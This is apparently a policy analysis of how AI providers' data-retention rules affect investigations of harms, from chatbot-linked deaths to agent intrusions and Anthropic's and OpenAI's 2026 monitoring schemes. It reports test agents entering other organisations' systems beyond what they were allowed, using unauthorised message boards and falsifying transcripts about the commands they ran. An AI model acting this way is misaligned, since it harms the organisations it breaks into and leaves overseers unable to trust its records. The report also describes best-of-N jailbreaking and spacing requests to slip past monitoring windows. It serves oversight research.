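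Anthropic also tested whether the results could reveal too much. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the group descriptions. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially for future studies, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare patterns an investigator might be looking for.

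### Questions that nobody asked in time

Anthropic has published the pilot's results, but they cover only the questions that the three groups asked. In the earlier example of dangerous advice about drug doses in spring 2026, the published data might include a count of conversations about medicines. It would not show how many of the doses were wrong, because nobody had asked Claude to check them.

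An investigator with a new question needs Claude to read the original conversation again, even if Claude's summary of every conversation has been kept. The summary has to leave out most of a conversation to protect privacy, and whoever writes the question it answers decides what stays in. For example, the summary "the user asks how to treat back pain" leaves out the dose, the user's age and the other drugs they were taking.

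Researchers also can't combine the pilot's studies. Stanford's results show how many conversations involved consequential work, and Oxford's show how people seemed to feel. Claude could have answered both questions about the same conversation in a single run, but each group had its own random sample. Researchers would need a new sample and another privacy review to find out whether people were more frustrated when the stakes were higher.

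Anthropic could run a fixed set of questions on conversations every month and keep the counts, which would reveal far less about anyone than the conversations themselves. For known harms, this would give later investigators a consistent record from ordinary users, which Sharma and colleagues did not have. It would do little for a new kind of harm. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the tool on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a company can afford to run new questions on old conversations as the questions arise, as long as it still has the conversations. The pilot began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in August. By then, any chats from the April and May samples that users had deleted in May should have been gone from Anthropic's ordinary storage for weeks.

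## Harms discovered late and the records that remained, 2025 to 2026

An investigation of a death or a break-in needs the specific conversations involved, while a study of a model's general behavior can use a sample. For six recent cases, court filings, company statements and news reports give enough dates to work out roughly how long it took to discover the harm and which records remained.

| Case | When it happened | When someone discovered it | Retention rule | Surviving record and its holder |
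|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's suicide | Chats from 1 September 2024 to 11 April 2025 | After his death on 11 April 2025 | ChatGPT: until the user deletes the chat | Saved chats: his parents and OpenAI |
| Killing of Suzanne Adams | Chats over some months up to August 2025 | After the killing in August 2025 | Same | Some chats: public. Full history: apparently OpenAI |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Banned account: up to June 2025. Second account: no dates published | Violation: June 2025. Link to the shooting: February 2026 | Same, but longer where security requires it | Information on both accounts: OpenAI, then the police |
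| Hugging Face intrusion | Main events 7 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | OpenAI's internal rule, unpublished | Agent transcripts: OpenAI |
| Medicare portal intrusion | 18 June 2026 | August 2026, by the 12th | OpenAI's internal rule, unpublished | Records of the agent's run: OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | From April 2026 | 23 to 24 July 2026 | Anthropic's internal rule, unpublished | Evaluation transcripts: Anthropic |

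In the three intrusion cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, for testing or training. No customer was involved, so the cases show how long discovery can take but not what information is unavailable to investigators under a customer's zero-data-retention contract.

### Adam Raine's saved chats

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from California. After he died, his parents spent ten days reading thousands of messages he had exchanged with ChatGPT, according to The Independent. They learned he had been talking to the chatbot for months about ending his life. In late August 2025, they sued OpenAI.

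The messages were still in Raine's saved chats. His parents would have seen the same history on his phone or by logging in to his account, because the app displays chats stored on OpenAI's servers. The company evidently also had the text. OpenAI (2025) says it gave the transcripts to the court under seal because the family's complaint had quoted selected portions that needed more context. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

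The parents cite their son's conversations with ChatGPT in blaming it for his death. OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed it had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). A court can't properly weigh either argument from a few excerpts or from the last month of chats alone. The family says Raine first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December, about four months before he died (Fortune, 2025).

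Classifier scores would have been a poor substitute for the text of the conversations. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the family's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If OpenAI had stored only the messages above 90%, the court would have 23 messages from more than seven months of conversation. The counts still help the family argue that OpenAI had warning signs.

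Under OpenAI's usual 30-day limit, any chats Raine deleted before his death should have been gone by 11 May, two days before the court order in the copyright case.

### Chats that the victim's family could not open

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him (Fortune, 2025).

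Raine's parents could read their son's chat history, but Adams was not the user, so her estate had no account to open. Much of what outsiders know comes from Soelberg, who posted videos of his conversations on YouTube, according to Feedbagel's lawsuit summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit Over ChatGPT's Role in Murder Case*. Fortune points out that the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. Soelberg chose what to publish, so the rest of his history could be much better or much worse for OpenAI.

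The estate alleges that OpenAI is refusing to provide the full logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Dataconomy adds that, according to the estate, the company invoked a separate confidentiality agreement. If the estate's claims are right, the logs exist but the estate can't get them, so a longer retention period would not have helped.

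It is also unclear who should control access to a dead user's chats. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* cites an Ars Technica report that OpenAI has no clear policy for handling user data after death. A dead user can't consent to disclosure, and the chats may contain private details about living people. But if only the user's heirs could see them, a company could withhold the best evidence about a killing from the victim's family.

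Deleted chats are more likely to have survived in Soelberg's case than in Raine's. If Soelberg deleted any in the three months before the killing, OpenAI should still have them in the archive it built under the copyright order.

### The account that OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account had been detected by systems that scan for misuse, including possible attempts to further violence.

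Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system flagged the account, staff reviewed it to decide whether to tell the police. They did not identify "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

In this case, OpenAI had recognised the conversations as a violation and issued a ban in June, between 225 and 254 days before the shooting, depending on the exact date. How much the conversations mattered became clear only later, when the old review became evidence about whether OpenAI could have helped prevent the shooting.

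After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) to provide information on the account, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI therefore still had some record of the account after banning it. That record may not have included the conversations, since a company can delete them and still keep a name, an email address and the reason for the ban. O'Leary does not explain in her letter what OpenAI kept or for how long.

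She does write that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today, because the company has since made its criteria more flexible. To reach that conclusion, someone must have compared the new criteria with either the chats themselves or the reviewers' notes. If the chats survived, Canadian investigators could judge for themselves whether the June decision was reasonable. With only the notes, they would have to assess the reviewers' judgement using what the reviewers themselves chose to write down.

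Van Rootselaar also had a second account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the RCMP had announced the name. Her name would have been of little use for searching de-identified copies.

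The police had sources of evidence besides OpenAI. An RCMP spokesman said the investigation included a thorough review of electronic devices, social media and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. A device might lead investigators to an account that the provider has not connected with the suspect.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

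In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events occurred, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI began investigating on 19 July and the next day asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in its investigation. When OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, it realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Seven to thirteen days had passed by then, and each company still had recent records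 to compare with the other's.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in late May an internal team at OpenAI saw its models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. From late May, it took OpenAI seven or eight weeks to recognise how serious the problem was. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood did not determine when the company first became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, which was outside the period the reviewers examined.

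OpenAI was slower to discover that another of its agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the incident in August, which means it took between 44 and 55 days to discover. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, and staff there noticed the message the next day.

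*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have found out without that email.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. It searched 141,006 stored evaluation runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it was discovered between 85 and 114 days after it happened. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

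### Why discovery took so long

Almost all of Anthropic's lag passed before anyone started this search, which took about two days. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare incident in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and nobody knows how much later it would have found the incident otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A company that searches its logs every week can manage with a much shorter retention period than one that searches them only after a scandal.

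A small random sample would not have been enough for Anthropic's search. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic would have had to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and one run affected each of the other two. To have a 95% chance of finding all three organisations, Anthropic would have had to sample about 97.5% of the runs.

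Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, with AI models doing much of the work on about 7,000 dedicated processors. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Even if OpenAI stopped deleting its internal records when it recognised the Hugging Face connection on 20 July, some of them must already have been more than seven months old, far older than the usual limit for API customers' logs.

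Anthropic's transcripts included Claude's written reasoning, so the company could see when each model had recognised that its target was real and whether it then stopped. A list of network connections would have shown that Claude reached an outside system, but not what Claude believed about that system.

Agents can also falsify records. MeriTalk reported that about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts METR evaluated contained places where an agent had made it appear that it had run a different command. METR described the falsification as small-scale, but an investigator who has only the agent's transcript may be reading a false account of what the agent did. The target's own logs or the provider's network records are a useful check.

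Outsiders have had much less evidence. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs. Australia's prime minister had said that the agent got around blocks on the portal, but a review of archived copies of the website suggested that it might not have needed to. The archived copies are evidence of how the site worked, but settling the disagreement would require the agent's logs.

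### What thirty-day deletion would have left

Suppose that in each case the company had deleted everything after 30 days and had stopped deleting as soon as someone discovered the harm. The second assumption is generous to the company, because suspending deletion usually takes time.

| Case | Time from the events to discovery | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | At least 222 days from the first message | At best the last 30 days of chats, 14% of the period |
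| Soelberg | Start date unknown | At best the last 30 days before the killing |
| Tumbler Ridge, banned account | 225 to 254 days from the ban to the shooting | Nothing |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Start date unknown | Anything written from 27 January 2026, and possibly a little earlier |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 13 days | Everything from 7 to 13 July, but nothing from May |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 55 days | Nothing |
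| Anthropic's earliest incident | 85 to 114 days | Nothing |

In Raine's case, at most 14% could have survived. His parents spent ten days reading. Even if they had started on the day he died, the share would have fallen to 9% by the time they finished unless someone had suspended deletion. Without a suspension, everything would have been gone by late August, when they sued. The conversations from December, when the family says he first mentioned suicide, would have disappeared before his death.

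The date for the second Tumbler Ridge account is that of O'Leary's 26 February letter. OpenAI had found the account by then. On that day, a 30-day store would have reached back to 27 January, covering at least the last two weeks before the shooting.

Under a 30-day retention period, records of the Medicare run from 18 June would have been deleted on 18 July, a day before OpenAI began investigating the July intrusion. Suspending all deletion on the morning the investigation began would have been too late to save them.

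A 90-day period would have preserved the Medicare run, but at Anthropic it would have reached back only to about 25 April, so the earliest incidents might still have been lost. A 180-day period would have covered all three agent cases. It would have kept conversations from about 81% of Raine's period of use, but none from the banned Tumbler Ridge account. These last two cases suggest that 180 days can be too short when one person suffers or causes the harm, because the conversations become important only after something terrible happens. The same period had looked ample in the earlier example of a 120-day fault.

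OpenAI's systems and staff had both flagged the Tumbler Ridge account as worrying in June 2025. A longer retention period for flagged conversations, like Anthropic's two-year rule, would have been enough to keep that account's chats, so companies don't need to store everyone's chats for nine months. Raine's chats survived in his own history without any such rule.

### Cases that leave nothing to find

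These six cases can't show how often evidence is lost, because each became known with the help of a surviving record. Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told their son by reading his chats. If he had used temporary chats and nobody had looked within 30 days, probably nobody would have connected his suicide to a chatbot. Soelberg's killing of his mother would have been in the news anyway, but without his videos and saved history, her estate might have had no reason to sue OpenAI.

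The effect is even stronger for the agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic found by searching old runs. Without records of those runs, investigators would have had no case, since the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and Services Australia might not have noticed anything either.

This bias can make a short retention period look better than it is. Imagine 100 intrusions that a company can discover only from its own logs. It would find 40 of them within 30 days and the other 60 later, if the logs still existed. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it finds only the first 40. Its staff could sincerely report that 30 days had been long enough for every intrusion they knew of, although they had missed the other 60.

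The lags measured in 2026 have a similar limit. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it can't include older incidents. Its investigators had not finished by October. Incidents that are harder to recognise may take longer to find, which would make the typical lag look shorter than it is.

Several incidents are missing from the table because their exact dates are not public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes OpenAI agents' activity on American government websites in the summer of 2026. OpenAI found some of this activity in the same review. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, said one agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. The department said its system reviews had found no evidence of an impact. Both statements could be true. A failed attempt may leave little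 trace on the target's systems, in which case an investigator would need the agent's own records.

If a zero-data-retention customer's agent did the same thing and the target didn't notice, the customer might have the only record and might have no reason to check it.

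## Anthropic's thirty-day requirement for its most capable models, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that customers could not use under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic required prompts and outputs from both to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only approved partners could use Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, mainly in hacking and biology. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the storage requirement overrode any ZDR terms a company had already negotiated.

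Anthropic calls these Covered Models, which its *Covered Models* defines as models whose substantial step up in capability creates elevated risk if people misuse them. Before the release, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By late November, *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and ordinary business accounts. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR on Anthropic's developer platform, in Claude Code, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep using older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, on their existing terms.

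On 12 June, soon after the rule took effect, Anthropic had access to the models revoked for all users, citing a US government export control directive (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retention requirement unchanged (Lutkus, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, 2026). Customers' first reactions were therefore based on at most three days of use.

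### Switching retention on

A customer with a zero-data-retention contract had to turn retention on before using a Covered Model. The table is based on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* as it stood on 26 July.

| Service | Where the customer changes the setting | Where the data stays, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Each workspace | With Anthropic |
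| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | The cloud environment | In AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | The cloud environment | In Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Each Azure subscription | Not stated |

Claude Code follows the retention setting of the workspace or cloud account the developer runs it through, so a company could create one workspace for Fable 5 and leave ZDR on everywhere else. But Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model, so it apparently also keeps requests that the same workspace sends to older models. An investigator could therefore find records there of how people used models that the requirement doesn't cover.

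AWS, Amazon's cloud division, applies the rule model by model. According to AWS's *Data retention* as of 16 June, Bedrock blocked any request to Fable 5 from an account set to zero retention. Turning on data sharing for Fable 5 did not turn it on for older models in the same account.

This left a gap in the traffic that Anthropic was most worried about. When a safeguard blocked a Fable 5 request, the customer could send it to Opus 4.8 instead. AWS then applied Opus 4.8's rules, so Anthropic would not receive the answer. Its investigators could presumably see only the suspicious question and the refusal. Forrester reports Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions.

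### Who may read the stored conversations

Anthropic's description of human access became looser within seven weeks. Under the launch-day version of *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations in software that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text.

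By 26 July, Anthropic's page mentioned a flag only as an example of what might open a conversation to reviewers, and the harm no longer had to be serious. Anthropic had also removed the reference to customers' requests and the promise to use export-blocking software, though it may still use the software. It still promised that staff could not read conversations by default, that only approved reviewers could gain access, and that a tamper-proof log would record every access.

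Reviewers cannot suppress or change entries in that log. This makes secret browsing much harder and would help identify who had opened a conversation if it leaked. Somebody still has to check the entries, because they can't establish that a reviewer had a good reason for access. Eligible customers can also add their own audit logs of access and control the encryption keys. A customer with the keys could presumably lock out an intruder, and perhaps an investigator as well.

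Anthropic also changed the exceptions to deletion. In June, it would keep a conversation beyond 30 days if the conversation was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. In July, it replaced the first exception with one for conversations that an automated system had flagged, which Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* noted can be kept for up to two years. The change matters if Fable 5 makes a dangerous mistake that no classifier flags. Staff could save those conversations under the June version by opening an investigation, but under the July version they would apparently have to let them expire. However, Anthropic's separate page on Covered Models still listed safety investigations as an exception in November.

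Anthropic put more detail in a technical white paper on its Trust Center, where it publishes security documents. According to Forrester, the paper covers how Anthropic uses and protects the data and when it keeps the data for longer than 30 days. By 23 October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* no longer mentioned the paper, so a new customer reading that page would not know to ask for it.

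### Misuse that appears only across requests

Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Requests made with a company's stolen password or API key can also look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

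OpenAI agrees about the problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, who described someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question alone could come from the company's own security team.

A simple calculation illustrates why the number of requests matters. Suppose the odds that an account is being misused start at 1 to 100,000, and that each related request multiplies those odds by 1.3. After n requests:

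odds = 1.3^n / 100,000

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Linked requests | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 27% |
| 60 | 99% |

One request is almost no evidence of misuse, but 40 raise the probability to 27%, which justifies a closer look. If the provider keeps conversations so briefly that it has only 20 of the 40, the probability is about 0.2%, and the account would probably go unnoticed. Even with all 40, nearly three in four accounts with this pattern would be innocent, so the provider would be wrong to ban them all automatically.

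The starting odds and the factor of 1.3 are invented, and the result is very sensitive to both. The calculation also assumes that the provider has linked the right requests, that all of them point towards misuse, and that each adds independent evidence. If every second request repeated the one before it, 40 requests would provide only as much evidence as 20, and the probability would fall back to 0.2%.

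The independence assumption also weakens the example as an argument for storing text. If each request multiplied the odds by a fixed amount, the provider could score it on arrival, update a running total for the account and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps some classifier results for ZDR customers. The provider needs the text when a request's meaning depends on the others, as with Houze's two questions, or when somebody later thinks of a new pattern to look for. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the strongest clue is the similarity between the prompts, which a system can't measure from separate danger scores.

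According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This is some evidence for keeping data for a while, but choosing between three days and thirty would require knowing how long each attack lasted.

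A patient attacker could also exploit the thirty-day retention period by spreading the 40 requests evenly over 60 days, so that the store never held more than about 20 of them at once.

It is harder to tell whether the rule has caught misuse of the Covered Models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Retention may also have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period. Eligible customers could still have ZDR when using the models involved in the reported cases.

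### What thirty days adds to an investigation

The new rule is a large improvement for investigating harms that are discovered quickly. Anthropic now keeps a former ZDR customer's conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, whereas previously it would normally have kept no text. In the earlier example of an ongoing harm that began 120 days earlier, investigators could read 25% of that customer's traffic instead of none.

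But as the previous section showed, many harms take longer than a month to discover, including the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's earliest evaluation incident.

Anthropic's August risk report describes a fault that took even longer to discover. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors, whose workers help assess its models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The fault also disabled the logging of classifier flags. It involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could still investigate because it had retained transcripts, which it searched with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

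If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, only the last 30 days of the eleven months would have remained when the gap ended. At a constant rate, that is about 9% of the exchanges, or roughly 12 million. Keeping flagged conversations for longer would not have helped, because the fault had switched off the flags. The clean result is only as reliable as Sonnet 5's judgement, and Anthropic still revised its earlier assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

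The limits on human review also suit the detection of misuse better than the investigation of a model's mistakes. In the earlier example of a hospital whose model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, the new rule would keep the summary for 30 days, but a classifier designed to detect hacking would be unlikely to flag it. In June, the hospital could have asked Anthropic in writing to read the conversation. The July wording does not mention such requests but could still allow them.

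Anthropic allows the retained data to be used for more purposes than OpenAI's 2023 terms did. Forrester reports that Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or for anything unrelated to safety. A study of dangerous medical errors is related to safety, so the promise would allow it.

### Objections from regulated industries and Microsoft

The customers most likely to have ZDR were also the least able to give it up. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the requirement a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to feel the same. A healthcare user asked whether Anthropic would sign a HIPAA contract, since their existing one was with AWS. Lutkus warned doctors, lawyers and financial firms to think before giving Fable 5 another sensitive document.

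Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected to the change at Amazon in particular. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, he argued that customers had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the companies that made the models, and that passing their prompts to Anthropic would remove that reason. He also worried that European companies' data would come within reach of American legal demands. AWS is itself an American company, so the risk was not entirely new, but under ZDR there had been almost no text to demand.

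InfoQ also criticized how AWS launched the new setting. AWS released it at the same time as the models, without warning security teams, and logged changes to it under a source that many of their alarms did not cover. Administrators could block the setting across a whole company, but only if they found the instructions. Otherwise, an engineer who wanted to try Fable 5 might agree to retention before the company's lawyers knew about it.

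The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported on 10 June that Fable 5 was missing from the list of models in employees' version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, although Microsoft had already offered the model to Copilot and Foundry customers. Employees could still use Claude models that ran under ZDR. Reuters repeated the report and added that the concerns centred on customer data and confidential information, and that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the terms. Windows Central noted that an investigation of flagged content could expose that content to a rival company. All three accounts rest on The Verge's unnamed sources, and none establishes that Microsoft had rejected the model permanently.

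Some security chiefs welcomed the rule. On launch day, Anthropic's page carried endorsements from Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic had chosen whom to quote, and by 26 July it had removed both endorsements.

Anthropic replied to critics that the rule applied to only a few models, that it would not train on the data, and that it strictly controlled who could read it. Anthropic now lists several ways to use Covered Models with patient data under a HIPAA contract, including its health-data API and some Enterprise products. These still involve 30-day retention. According to AWS's June documentation, customers with compliance problems could apply for ZDR on individual models, and the model's developer would take part in the decision. But according to Anthropic's own page, ZDR was unavailable.

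In a passage of its August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential" for stopping attacks that span several requests. Its willingness to risk losing business suggests that it believed the rule was essential. That doesn't show that Anthropic or its cloud partners had to hold the data, and in September the company announced a temporary ZDR option and a system that would let customers store the data themselves.

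### Whether the data left Amazon

AWS and Anthropic have published contradictory statements about where Bedrock customers' data goes. Their dates suggest that the arrangement changed.

On 9 June, AWS told customers in a blog post that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". In a separate June announcement, AWS (2026) promised that Bedrock keeps data within AWS, so its initial statements contradicted each other. Consistent with the blog post, AWS wrote in its technical documentation of 16 June that it shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days.

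By 26 July, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS". The launch post for Fable 5.1, which HKU SPACE had reproduced by 1 September in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, described a new setting under which Amazon staff review the data inside AWS. ConductAtlas recorded that on 2 September AWS removed from its terms a reference to the agreement governing data transfers to Anthropic. In *Data retention*, as it stood on 23 November, AWS called the June setting "legacy" and said it does not share content with model developers, even for customers who never changed the setting.

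In June, AWS required permission to send the data to Anthropic. By the start of September, and perhaps as early as July, it had switched to keeping and reviewing the data itself. It is unclear how much Anthropic received in between, because AWS's November statement covers only what happens "today". A company that used Fable 5 on Bedrock between 9 and 12 June should assume that Anthropic received its prompts, though the ordinary copies should have expired by mid-July.

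The later arrangement answers much of Farris's objection, but it also splits the evidence between AWS and Anthropic. If an attacker sends 20 of the 40 related requests through Bedrock and the other 20 through Anthropic's own platform, each company has only 20 requests to examine unless they compare findings. Based on 20 requests, the probability of misuse is 0.2%.

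## Monitoring data held by the customer, August to December 2026

In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for misuse across many requests without keeping readable copies of business customers' conversations. In both systems, the customer controls the text, software searches it, and the provider's staff learn only that something set off an alert. This is better for investigators than ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), which leaves the provider's software nothing to search. But the customer who controls the text may be the suspect, or may have no interest in looking for misuse.

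### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August for API customers with ZDR. Until then, it had checked these customers' requests one at a time. Suppose somebody at a bank uses a series of innocent-looking questions to plan an attack on another company's systems. According to OpenAI, the questions and answers stay on infrastructure the bank controls, and automated systems analyse the related exchanges together. If they detect the pattern, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversations, even after an alert.

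The alert may be mistaken, for example because the bank's own security team was running an authorised test. The bank can then check its records and appeal, but OpenAI sees only the records the bank chooses to send in support.

OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys. The monitoring software must still decrypt the text to analyse it, and the August announcement does not explain how. The existing exception for images of possible child sexual abuse applies to both versions.

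The announcement also gives no retention period. A customer with ordinary ZDR need not keep any data, but PSP could not compare a new request with earlier ones the customer had deleted. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, likewise says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time. OpenAI will presumably have to require a minimum period or store a summary of past requests, but in August it had announced neither.

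### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November.

The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and gives the monitoring software permission to use it. When someone sends Claude a request, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The provider then deletes its temporary copy.

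Software occasionally scans the stored records. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Bloomberg. It is unclear how often the scans run or how far back each one goes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment.

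If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, the software creates a report called a Safety Case. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi writes that the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

In September, Anthropic said these flags go directly to customers, with no review by its own employees required. In November, Turow said that Anthropic also gets an alert, though it can't open the related data. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both learn that a customer's traffic has looked suspicious, but neither can see what the customer wrote.

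Exame reports that the customer's own staff can't read the records directly either, because they are in a protected format. This is a sensible protection against a curious administrator, but it makes "customer-held data" a little misleading. To review a flagged transcript, the security team would need either a tool that decrypts the record or a separate log of its own. Without such a tool, a company that keeps no log could have weeks of evidence in its cloud account that it can't read.

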